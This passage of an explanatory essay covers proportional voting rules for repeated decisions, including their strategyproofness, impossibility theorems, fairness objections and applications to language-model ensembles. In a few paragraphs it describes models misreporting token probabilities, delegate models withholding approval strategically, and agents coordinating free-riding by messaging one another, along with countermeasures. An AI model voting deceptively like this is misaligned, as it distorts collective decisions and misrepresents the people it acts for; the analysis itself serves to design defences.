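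If voter 1 votes honestly, they lose round 2 on the tie-break but win rounds 3 and 4. If they free-ride, they win round 2, but this raises their allies' loads and leaves their rivals' loads low, so they lose the next two rounds. Counting round 1, free-riding lowers voter 1's satisfaction from 3 to 2. In simulations, Lackner and colleagues found that free-riding helped more often than it hurt, but that the risk was significant.

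### Delegates, operators and agendas

If language models vote on behalf of committee members, a member could tell their model not to approve anything that is sure to pass. The operator of a model in an ensemble could do the same with tokens. Suppose the plain model and the emoji model have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and disagree only about every tenth token. If the emoji model's operator makes it report low probabilities for the nine tokens in between, the plain model bears the whole load for them, which raises its load by 12.9. Winning a token raises the emoji model's load by only 3.33, so it wins every contested token. Leaving the loads unchanged after unanimous votes would not prevent this, because the misreporting makes the votes look contested. The danger arises mainly when different parties control the models, since a developer who runs all of them can simply change the weights.

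Chandak and colleagues point out that under online rules, the chair can influence the results by choosing the order of the issues, even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose five people vote on a budget and a venue. Three of them always agree, while the other two agree with each other only about the budget. If the budget comes first, Sequential Phragmén gives the majority both decisions. If the venue comes first, the majority wins the venue and the minority wins the budget, because the minority's level would be 1/2, lower than the majority's 2/3. PAV would give the minority the budget in either order, because it considers all the votes together. An organisation using an online rule could limit the chair's power by taking issues in the order they arrive or drawing the order at random.

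### Exaggerated scoring vectors

When a system averages everyone's scoring vectors into a fixed rule, there are no past decisions to take into account, so voters cannot free-ride, but they can still gain by exaggerating. Feffer and colleagues model this as a game between a majority and a minority. Each group reports a vector of length 1, which may differ from its true one, and wants the average to point as closely as possible in the direction of its true vector.

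Whatever the minority reports, the majority can make the average point in any direction it likes, including exactly along its own true vector. It has more than half the weight, so it can always cancel the minority's sideways pull. The minority can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most

arcsin(α / (1 − α)),

where α is the minority's share of the population. For a 30% minority this is 25.4°. Against an honest majority, misreporting can therefore help. A minority with exactly opposite views wins no disputes if it is honest, but could win 14% of them by reporting a vector at a right angle to the resulting average.

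The majority can respond, however. A pure equilibrium is a pair of definite reports, with no randomising, from which neither group can gain by changing its own report alone. Feffer and colleagues prove that in any such equilibrium the average equals the majority's true vector, so the majority wins every dispute. Suppose the true vectors are 120° apart, with the majority's at (1, 0). Honest reports would give a 30% minority 21% of the disputes. In equilibrium, the minority reports (0, 1) and the majority reports (0.90, −0.43). The average is

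0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0),

which points exactly where the majority wants.

A pure equilibrium exists only if the angle between the true vectors is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), or 154.6° for this minority. At larger angles, the minority does better by pulling the average around in the opposite direction. The majority then has a reason to change its report too, and the groups never settle on fixed reports.

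The game assumes that people report their vectors directly. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members need not collude, as long as they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Visitors to the Moral Machine website knew neither, so the result is more relevant to a small organisation where people know one another's views.

The angular mean of Baharav and colleagues gives honest minorities a better share, but it may be easier to exploit. A 30% minority whose vector is 90° from the majority's wins 30% of the disputes if it reports honestly. If it reports a vector at 170° instead, the angle between the angular mean and the majority's vector grows from 27° to 51°, and the minority wins 57%. The majority could respond by exaggerating in the opposite direction. Random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if that person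 is drawn, and then an honest report is best.

### Honesty in the current round

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their satisfaction over the whole series of rounds by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Borodin and Lueger define a weaker property for online voting. A rule is online strategyproof if, given the earlier rounds and everyone else's current votes, no voter can gain *in the current round* by misreporting in that round.

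Choosing the alternative with the most approvals is fully strategyproof. Sequential Phragmén is only online strategyproof, and so is the Method of Equal Shares if it stops when voters can't afford any alternative. It is an open question whether any way of filling the remaining rounds preserves this property. Under both rules, removing a losing alternative from a ballot never changes the winner, and adding an alternative either leaves the winner unchanged or makes the added alternative win. A voter who dislikes the current winner can therefore change the result only by falsely approving another alternative they dislike, which gains them nothing.

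Online strategyproofness is reassuring if voters care mainly about the present or have no idea what comes next. It doesn't rule out free-riding, where a voter misreports without losing anything now and benefits later. Borodin and Lueger show this for Equal Shares with three voters and four rounds. Each voter starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs 3/4. All three voters agree in the first three rounds and then want different things. If they are honest, each has only 1/4 left for the last round, and the rule stops. If voter 3 withholds approval in rounds 2 and 3, the other two pay for those decisions, and voter 3 has enough left to buy the fourth alone.

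Borodin and Lueger also study the "price of manipulability", which is how much misreporting can weaken a proportionality guarantee. If one voter gains by misreporting, JR still holds for everyone's true preferences. Groups without that voter keep their guarantee, and any group that includes the voter now has a member who approves at least one decision.

Misreporting can weaken PJR more. Thirty out of 100 voters who agree in all of 1,000 rounds are entitled to 300 decisions. If one of them hides this agreement, the rule treats only 29 as agreeing and guarantees them 290. If many voters misreport successfully, the general bound is far weaker and allows an outcome in which all thirty approve the same ten decisions and no others. It is unclear whether any actual rule performs this badly.

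Taking turns in a fixed order, a rule Borodin and Lueger call Temporal Serial Dictator, avoids the problem. A ballot counts only on the voter's own turn, when an honest ballot already guarantees a decision they like, so the rule is fully strategyproof.

After q complete cycles, a group of g voters has approved at least q · g decisions, and before the next cycle ends, PJR requires at most (q + 1) · g. The fixed shortfall from PJR mentioned earlier is therefore at most g decisions. In a short series, that can be every decision the group deserves. If five out of ten voters agree in both rounds of a two-round series, they deserve one decision, but they get none when the first two turns go to voters outside the group.

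The rule that encourages honest voting produced lower average satisfaction in the simulations, although they assumed that everybody votes honestly under the other rules too.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Chandak and colleagues write that no proportional rule for repeated decisions can be strategyproof, and that this follows from known theorems. Borodin and Lueger call the same claim a reasonable conjecture that nobody has proved. They refer to Peters's 2018 theorem about electing committees, in which each candidate can win only one seat. The theorem doesn't apply directly to repeated decisions, because they can choose the same alternative many times.

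Chandak and colleagues also rely on a theorem that does transfer to repeated decisions, from *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022). It concerns elections in which voters approve parties and a party can win several seats. Such an election is equivalent to a series of decisions in which the alternatives and the votes never change. A strategyproof rule for repeated decisions must also be strategyproof in this special case, because one way to misreport is to cast the same false ballot in every round.

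Translated into rounds, the theorem is that no rule can be anonymous, strategyproof and satisfy Weak PJR if

- there are at least three rounds,
- there are at least four alternatives, and
- the number of voters is a multiple of twice the number of rounds.

A rule is anonymous if its decisions stay the same when two voters swap all their ballots. If there are more alternatives than rounds, even Weak JR is impossible under these conditions.

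Delemazure and colleagues used a computer to prove the smallest case, with six voters, three seats and four parties. They turned the requirements into a logical formula with more than 21 million constraints, and a solver showed in less than a minute that no voting rule could satisfy them all. Induction extends the result to larger elections, and a separate proof-checking program confirmed it.

Chandak and colleagues are therefore right about anonymous rules under these conditions, but their statement is too general. Delemazure and colleagues only conjecture that the theorem also holds without anonymity. They also point out that the conflict disappears when the number of seats is a multiple of the number of voters, because each voter can then fill an equal number of seats. With repeated decisions, taking turns is likewise strategyproof and satisfies PJR in full after any number of complete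 cycles.

The theorem applies only when there are at least twice as many voters as rounds. It covers 60 people making ten decisions, but not five language models voting on 1,000 tokens. Most of the AI systems discussed here have many more rounds than voters, so in practice an organisation has to decide how much satisfaction it is willing to give up for a rule that rewards honesty.

### Whether models make manipulation easier

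Successful free-riding requires computation and information. Lackner and colleagues prove that under PAV it is NP-hard even to determine whether a voter can withhold approval in a given round without changing the winner. If a PAV-like rule instead decides one round at a time, this is easy to check, but determining whether free-riding would benefit the voter over the whole series of rounds is NP-complete.

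These results offer little protection against free-riding by software. They concern the hardest cases, and Lackner and colleagues note that modern solvers can often handle such problems. If a voter has ten chances to free-ride in a short series, a computer needs to simulate only 1,024 combinations.

The manipulator's lack of information is probably a better defence, since they also have to know how the others will vote later. But virtual democracy involves building models that predict those votes. Anyone with access to all the models could simulate likely future rounds and look for lies that would work in their favour.

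Voters who free-ride on the same alternative without coordinating may make it lose. For example, copies of one model with similar instructions might all withhold approval at once and defeat an alternative they all want. Agents that can message one another could avoid this by agreeing on who withholds approval in each round.

Voting through a scoring vector makes free-riding harder. When participants at 412 Food Rescue answered the survey, they could not know which donations would come up or who would win them. Their weights also applied to every decision, so someone who pretended to dislike short journeys to oppose popular nearby pantries would get a model that also opposed other nearby recipients when the vote was close. The main way to gain influence is to exaggerate preferences, as in the game that Feffer and colleagues describe. People can do this most directly if they set their weights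 by hand.

A language model that follows written instructions has no such restriction, so it can approve honestly when the vote is close and withhold approval when the result is certain. Letting people change their instructions between rounds keeps the votes up to date, but it also lets them react to the loads. An organisation could reduce the risk by keeping the loads and the other votes secret until each round is over. It could also compare each model's votes with its owner's answers to earlier questions, and investigate when a model keeps rejecting popular options that its owner seems to like.

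## Objections to dividing decisions by group size

Preventing manipulation is worthwhile only if the shares that honest voting produces are fair. The main argument for proportional shares is that they give people equal influence over time. If a group of 70 voters always disagrees with a group of 30, splitting 100 decisions 70–30 gives both groups one decision per person. Majority rule gives the larger group 1.4 decisions per person and the smaller group none. Splitting the decisions equally gives each member of the smaller group 2.3 times as much influence as a member of the larger one.

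A second argument is that some groups would always lose under majority rule. The usual defense of majority rule, that today's losers may win tomorrow, doesn't help a group whose opponents' models keep voting the same way. Politics already has something like proportional shares. Chandak and colleagues give the example of Germany's 2021–25 coalition government, whose three parties had won 26%, 15% and 12% of the vote. If the parties disagreed on everything, proportional shares would give them 49, 28 and 23 out of every 100 policy decisions.

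Both arguments are about fairness to voters. A way of dividing decisions that is fair to voters may be unfair to other people the decisions affect, such as patients who need a kidney.

### Like cases and checkerboard laws

Suppose 100 models decide who gets each kidney. In one kind of case, 70 always favour the younger patient and 30 always favour the one who has waited longer. If the same choice comes up three times, Sequential Phragmén gives the first two kidneys to the younger patient and the third to the one who has waited longer. The third younger patient does not get a kidney only because it is the minority's turn.

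The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised laws like this in *Law's Empire* (1986), calling them "checkerboard" laws. *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* (Marmor, 2004) discusses his best-known example, a law that allows or forbids abortion depending on whether a woman's date of birth is odd or even. Most people find such a law unacceptable. Dworkin concedes that it might seem fair to voters, since each side gets part of what it wants, and that each side might prefer it to total defeat, since it prevents some of what that side considers wrong. He argues that people object because they also care about integrity, which requires the state to act on a coherent set of principles. Nobody thinks the morality of abortion depends on birthdays, so no single person could defend the whole law.

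Dworkin accepts arbitrary divisions on matters of policy, such as which streets allow shops or which days people may park. The objection therefore applies to allocating kidneys but not to friends choosing between films and golf. Distributing food donations falls in between, because volunteers' travel time is a practical matter, while the priority given to poor neighbourhoods is partly a question of justice.

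Other philosophers dispute Dworkin's explanation. Westmoreland, in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*, rejects the claim that only integrity condemns checkerboard laws. Marmor thinks the abortion law is bad simply because there is no good reason to distinguish women by birthday. An arbitrary line can be justified when there is a good reason to draw one somewhere, as with the voting age. On this view, a proportional rule is justified only if saving a minority from permanent defeat is a good enough reason to treat two identical patients differently.

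Marmor also argues against making integrity an ideal. People in a free society hold conflicting but reasonable moral views, and a perfectly coherent body of law would have to follow one of them and exclude the rest. Compromise between parties often makes the law less coherent, but Marmor considers it a virtue of democracy. This argument supports proportional shares, but only up to a point. When parties trade votes, one may get its way on schools and the other on taxes, and each law can still treat everyone it covers alike. But if groups take turns deciding what happens to identical patients, those patients are not treated alike.

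One solution is to vote on general questions instead of individual cases. The minority might decide how much waiting time should count, and the majority how much age should count. The resulting policy would apply to every patient. But this leaves far fewer decisions to divide between groups. If there are ten questions, a group with less than 10% of the voters is not guaranteed to decide any of them.

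A single compromise rule, such as the angular mean, also treats identical patients identically, because a patient's score depends only on the patient's features, so it avoids the objection to taking turns. It does not fully meet Dworkin's demand for a principle that somebody could defend, because it may give great weight to a factor that neither side cares much about.

### Unequal stakes

If only rounds are counted, a lorry-load of food counts the same as a box of bread, so a minority's 30% of the donations could all be small ones.

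*Fair Public Decision Making* (2016) lets each voter have a utility for every alternative, which is a number for how much the voter values it. Voter i's proportional share is then

(1/n) × (the sum, over all rounds, of the highest utility that voter i could get).

For example, Ana and Ben face four decisions and disagree about all of them. The table shows what winning each decision is worth to each person, and losing is worth nothing.

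| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

If Ana wins decisions 2 and 3 and Ben wins 1 and 4, each has a satisfaction of 2, which meets every guarantee from JR to FJR+. But Ana's utility is only 2 and Ben's is 4. If Ana wins decision 1 and Ben wins the other three, their utilities rise to 7 and 9, but this outcome violates PJR because Ana wins only one decision. A guarantee based on how many decisions each voter wins can therefore rule out an outcome that both voters would prefer.

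Even when measured in utility, a proportional share for everyone is not always possible. If decision 1 were worth 7 to both of them and the others 1 each, whoever lost decision 1 could get at most 3, less than the proportional share of 5. *Fair Public Decision Making* therefore also considers weaker standards. One is based on the utility that voters would get by taking turns deciding issues. Another guarantees each voter the utility of winning a proportional number of issues, assuming they are the ones that voter values least, which is only 2 in this example.

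Voters who report their own utilities may also exaggerate. A voter gains nothing by doubling every number, because their proportional share doubles too, but could gain by overstating the importance of one decision relative to the others. A public measure, such as a donation's weight, is safer where one exists. Under Sequential Phragmén, a 500-kilogram donation could add ten times as much load as a 50-kilogram one. This accounts for differences between donations, but not for one voter caring more than another about the same donation.

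### Decisions that depend on one another

Dividing linked decisions between groups can produce a result nobody wants. If half of a council wants a bridge and a road leading to it, and the other half wants neither, giving each side one decision might produce a bridge with no road.

In *Proportionality Guarantees in Elections with Interdependent Issues*, Brill, Markakis and colleagues study ballots that let voters state such conditions. In their example, a town is choosing districts for a park, a pedestrian area and a community centre. One voter worries about traffic and approves the community centre only if the pedestrian area is in the same district. Another approves a project only if no other project is in the same district.

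Brill and colleagues use a demanding standard that protects any group whose members care about the same issues, even if they want different things. A rule meets it to degree α if, in every group V, at least one member has a satisfaction greater than

α · r · |V|/n − 1,

where r is the number of issues on which every member could be satisfied by some outcome. For separate yes-or-no questions, earlier work showed that a degree of 1/2 is possible. Dependencies lower what a rule can achieve. Consider 100 yes-or-no questions in 50 linked pairs, with four voters who each accept only one of the four possible answers to each pair, always a different one from the others. Every pair satisfies one voter on both questions and the other three on neither. A rule that treats the voters evenly satisfies each on 25 of the 100 questions, so the degree can be only about 1/4. With three linked questions and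 three options for each, a similar example limits it to about 1/27.

They also adapt the Method of Equal Shares so that voters can pay for several linked decisions at once. Supporters of the bridge could then save up for the bridge and the road together, instead of having to win each separately. This version is hard to compute in general.

Some combinations of decisions are impossible whatever the voters want. Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024), in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, restrict the final outcome to a list of permitted combinations. They let a group complain only if reversing some decisions it dislikes would give another permitted outcome. Even then, every permitted outcome may leave some group with a justified complaint. In their example, the first two of eight yes-or-no decisions must have the same answer, and so must the last six. Each of four voters wants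 a different one of the four permitted combinations. Whichever wins, one voter loses all eight decisions, although a quarter of the voters would normally deserve to win two. Reversing the first two decisions would give that voter two wins, but another voter would then lose all eight.

Chingoma and colleagues get better results for simple constraints such as "if we choose x, we must also choose y", for which adapted voting rules give approximate guarantees. A practical alternative is to combine linked decisions into one round. This prevents useless combinations, but it leaves fewer decisions to share and can produce a long list of options. In the town's case, three projects and three districts make 27 plans.

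### Preferences that should win no share

If 3% of voters want food to go only to people of their own ethnicity, a proportional rule might let them decide three of every 100 donations, while majority rule would let them decide none. Small groups whose preferences violate other people's rights are therefore a particular problem for proportional rules. But majority rule is worse when the majority has such preferences, so both kinds of rule need limits on what voters can decide.

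The simplest limit is a filter that removes unacceptable alternatives before each vote, but it can miss discrimination that appears only across many decisions. Each donation might go to an acceptable pantry even though the pantries in one neighbourhood never receive any, which may be discriminatory. The model used by Chingoma and colleagues can address this because it restricts whole outcomes. For example, it could require that each neighbourhood receive at least five out of 100 donations.

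Whoever sets the filter gains a great deal of power over how many decisions a group is entitled to. Suppose 30 out of 100 voters agree in 50 rounds, which entitles them to 15 decisions. If a filter removes their shared alternative in 40 of those rounds, and they share no other alternative in those rounds, their entitlement falls to 3. An auditor who sees only the remaining alternatives would find nothing wrong.

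Filtering out only violations of basic rights is difficult because people disagree about what those rights are. Marmor makes this point against John Rawls, a philosopher who wanted to keep arguments from religion and other comprehensive moral doctrines out of decisions about constitutional essentials. Marmor's example, from 2004, is same-sex marriage in the United States, which supporters considered a matter of basic rights and opponents could call a question of tradition rather than a constitutional matter.

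Anyone who sets a filter takes a position on such questions. An organisation can at least base its filter on existing law, publish it before voting starts, and require more than a simple majority to change it. It should also record which alternatives were removed and which voters approved of them, so that an auditor can check whether the filter mainly removes alternatives supported by one group.

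### Who counts, and for how much

A proportional rule divides decisions only among the voters included in the vote. If pantry clients have no models, as in Pittsburgh, their share of the decisions is zero.

"One person, one vote" is an obvious starting point for people, but it has no equivalent for language models because an operator can add copies. If three of ten models hold a view and their operator adds five more copies, they become eight out of 15, and their share rises from 30% to 53%. Under majority rule, they would go from losing every dispute to winning every one. But under a proportional rule every added copy increases their influence, while under majority rule added copies help only if they change who has the majority. A better approach is to assign each person or organisation a fixed weight and divide it among that party's models.

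The voters can also be moral theories. Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates then bargain and vote. Chandak and colleagues suggest that proportional rules could simulate this process, since the bargaining is hard to define precisely.

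Proportional shares are usually defended as fair to people who would otherwise lose every vote, but a moral theory is not a person and suffers no injustice by losing. A better argument is that shares reduce the risk of relying entirely on one theory that may be wrong. But if the aim is to act rightly, it makes little sense to follow a theory in one decision out of ten, whatever is at stake, because it has a 10% probability of being right. The same objection applies to voting on facts. It would be more sensible to follow that theory when the decision matters a great deal according to it and little according to the others.

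Bargaining could achieve this, because delegates can give up minor issues in exchange for major ones. Bostrom has them bargain as if each option's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This gives even the largest theory's delegates a reason to compromise. A rule that only counts approvals loses this benefit, so it would need to use utilities to be a good substitute. It would also need a way to set the weights, which Peters recognises is difficult when models represent ethical frameworks.

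### The cost in total approval

Proportional shares can lower the voters' total satisfaction. Teh measures the cost by dividing the highest possible total by the highest total that meets a given guarantee. For JR, if every voter approves at least one alternative in each round and there are at least as many rounds as voters, this ratio is at most

T / (T − n + 2√n − 1).

For 100 voters, the formula gives the following limits.

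| Rounds | Largest possible ratio | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 81% |
| 200 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.8% |

The method in the proof reserves one round for each voter, choosing rounds where this does little harm, and picks the most popular alternative in all the others. The reserved rounds make up a smaller share of a longer series. Teh also constructs cases that come very close to the limit.

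Under PJR and EJR, the loss can stay large however long the series is. In the earlier example of ten united voters and 90 divided ones, it stays at about 81%. Teh proves that the worst ratio for these guarantees still grows at least in proportion to √n when the number of rounds is a fixed multiple of the number of voters. The ratio can never exceed n for any of these guarantees.

Finding the outcome with the highest total among those that meet a guarantee can also be hard. *Temporal Elections* shows that this is NP-hard for a guarantee to individual voters, even though it is easy to find an outcome that meets the guarantee or one that has the highest total overall. Teh proves that the task is also NP-hard for JR, PJR and EJR, even when nobody's preferences change, and that even getting arbitrarily close to the best total is hard. It becomes much easier when the voters fall into a few types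 whose members always vote alike, as in a small ensemble.

These are worst cases, and in the Shasta County ballots PAV lowered average satisfaction by only two percentage points. In the paper on FJR+, Teh also shows that any outcome meeting this guarantee can be improved, if necessary, until no voter can be helped without hurting another, and still meet the guarantee. Any remaining loss in total satisfaction therefore comes from giving some voters more at the expense of others.

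Whether that is a real loss depends on how much each extra win is worth. Total satisfaction counts a voter's hundredth win as much as another voter's first. If each further win is worth less, as under PAV, the proportional split between two fixed camps gives the highest total value. The objection is strong if every win brings the same benefit, such as saving a volunteer half an hour of driving, but much weaker if people mainly want to avoid being ignored.

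### Drawing a voter at random, and talking first

Unlike Sequential Phragmén, random dictatorship with a new draw for every decision gives every younger patient in the kidney case the same 70% chance of getting the kidney, regardless of earlier decisions. Identical patients can still get different results, but losing a fair lottery is easier to justify to a patient than losing because it was somebody else's turn.

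Letting one randomly drawn person decide ignores everyone else, which is part of why economists consider it unsuitable for major decisions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the ethics of self-driving cars may be one such decision. They also cite Conitzer and colleagues' point that people may trust the preferences of their colleagues more than those of a random member of the public. For long-lasting policies, a rule that selects options many voters can accept is better.

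The other alternative is to have people discuss the issues before they vote. Feffer and colleagues cite Landemore and Page, and Pierson, who argue that discussion combined with voting can produce better outcomes than voting alone. Thousands of donations are too many to discuss one by one, but people can discuss which alternatives to exclude, how to weight the voters, which decisions matter most and which ones belong together. A formula cannot settle these questions. If people had debated them, some of the objections to letting language models represent those people would also be weaker.

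Discussion does not guarantee anyone a share of the decisions, because a majority can listen and still win every vote. But it can produce new options. If the group of 70 voters and the group of 30 find an alternative that 95 of the 100 approve, a majority vote would choose it, and in most cases so would Sequential Phragmén. If they don't find one, they still need a rule for sharing out the decisions.
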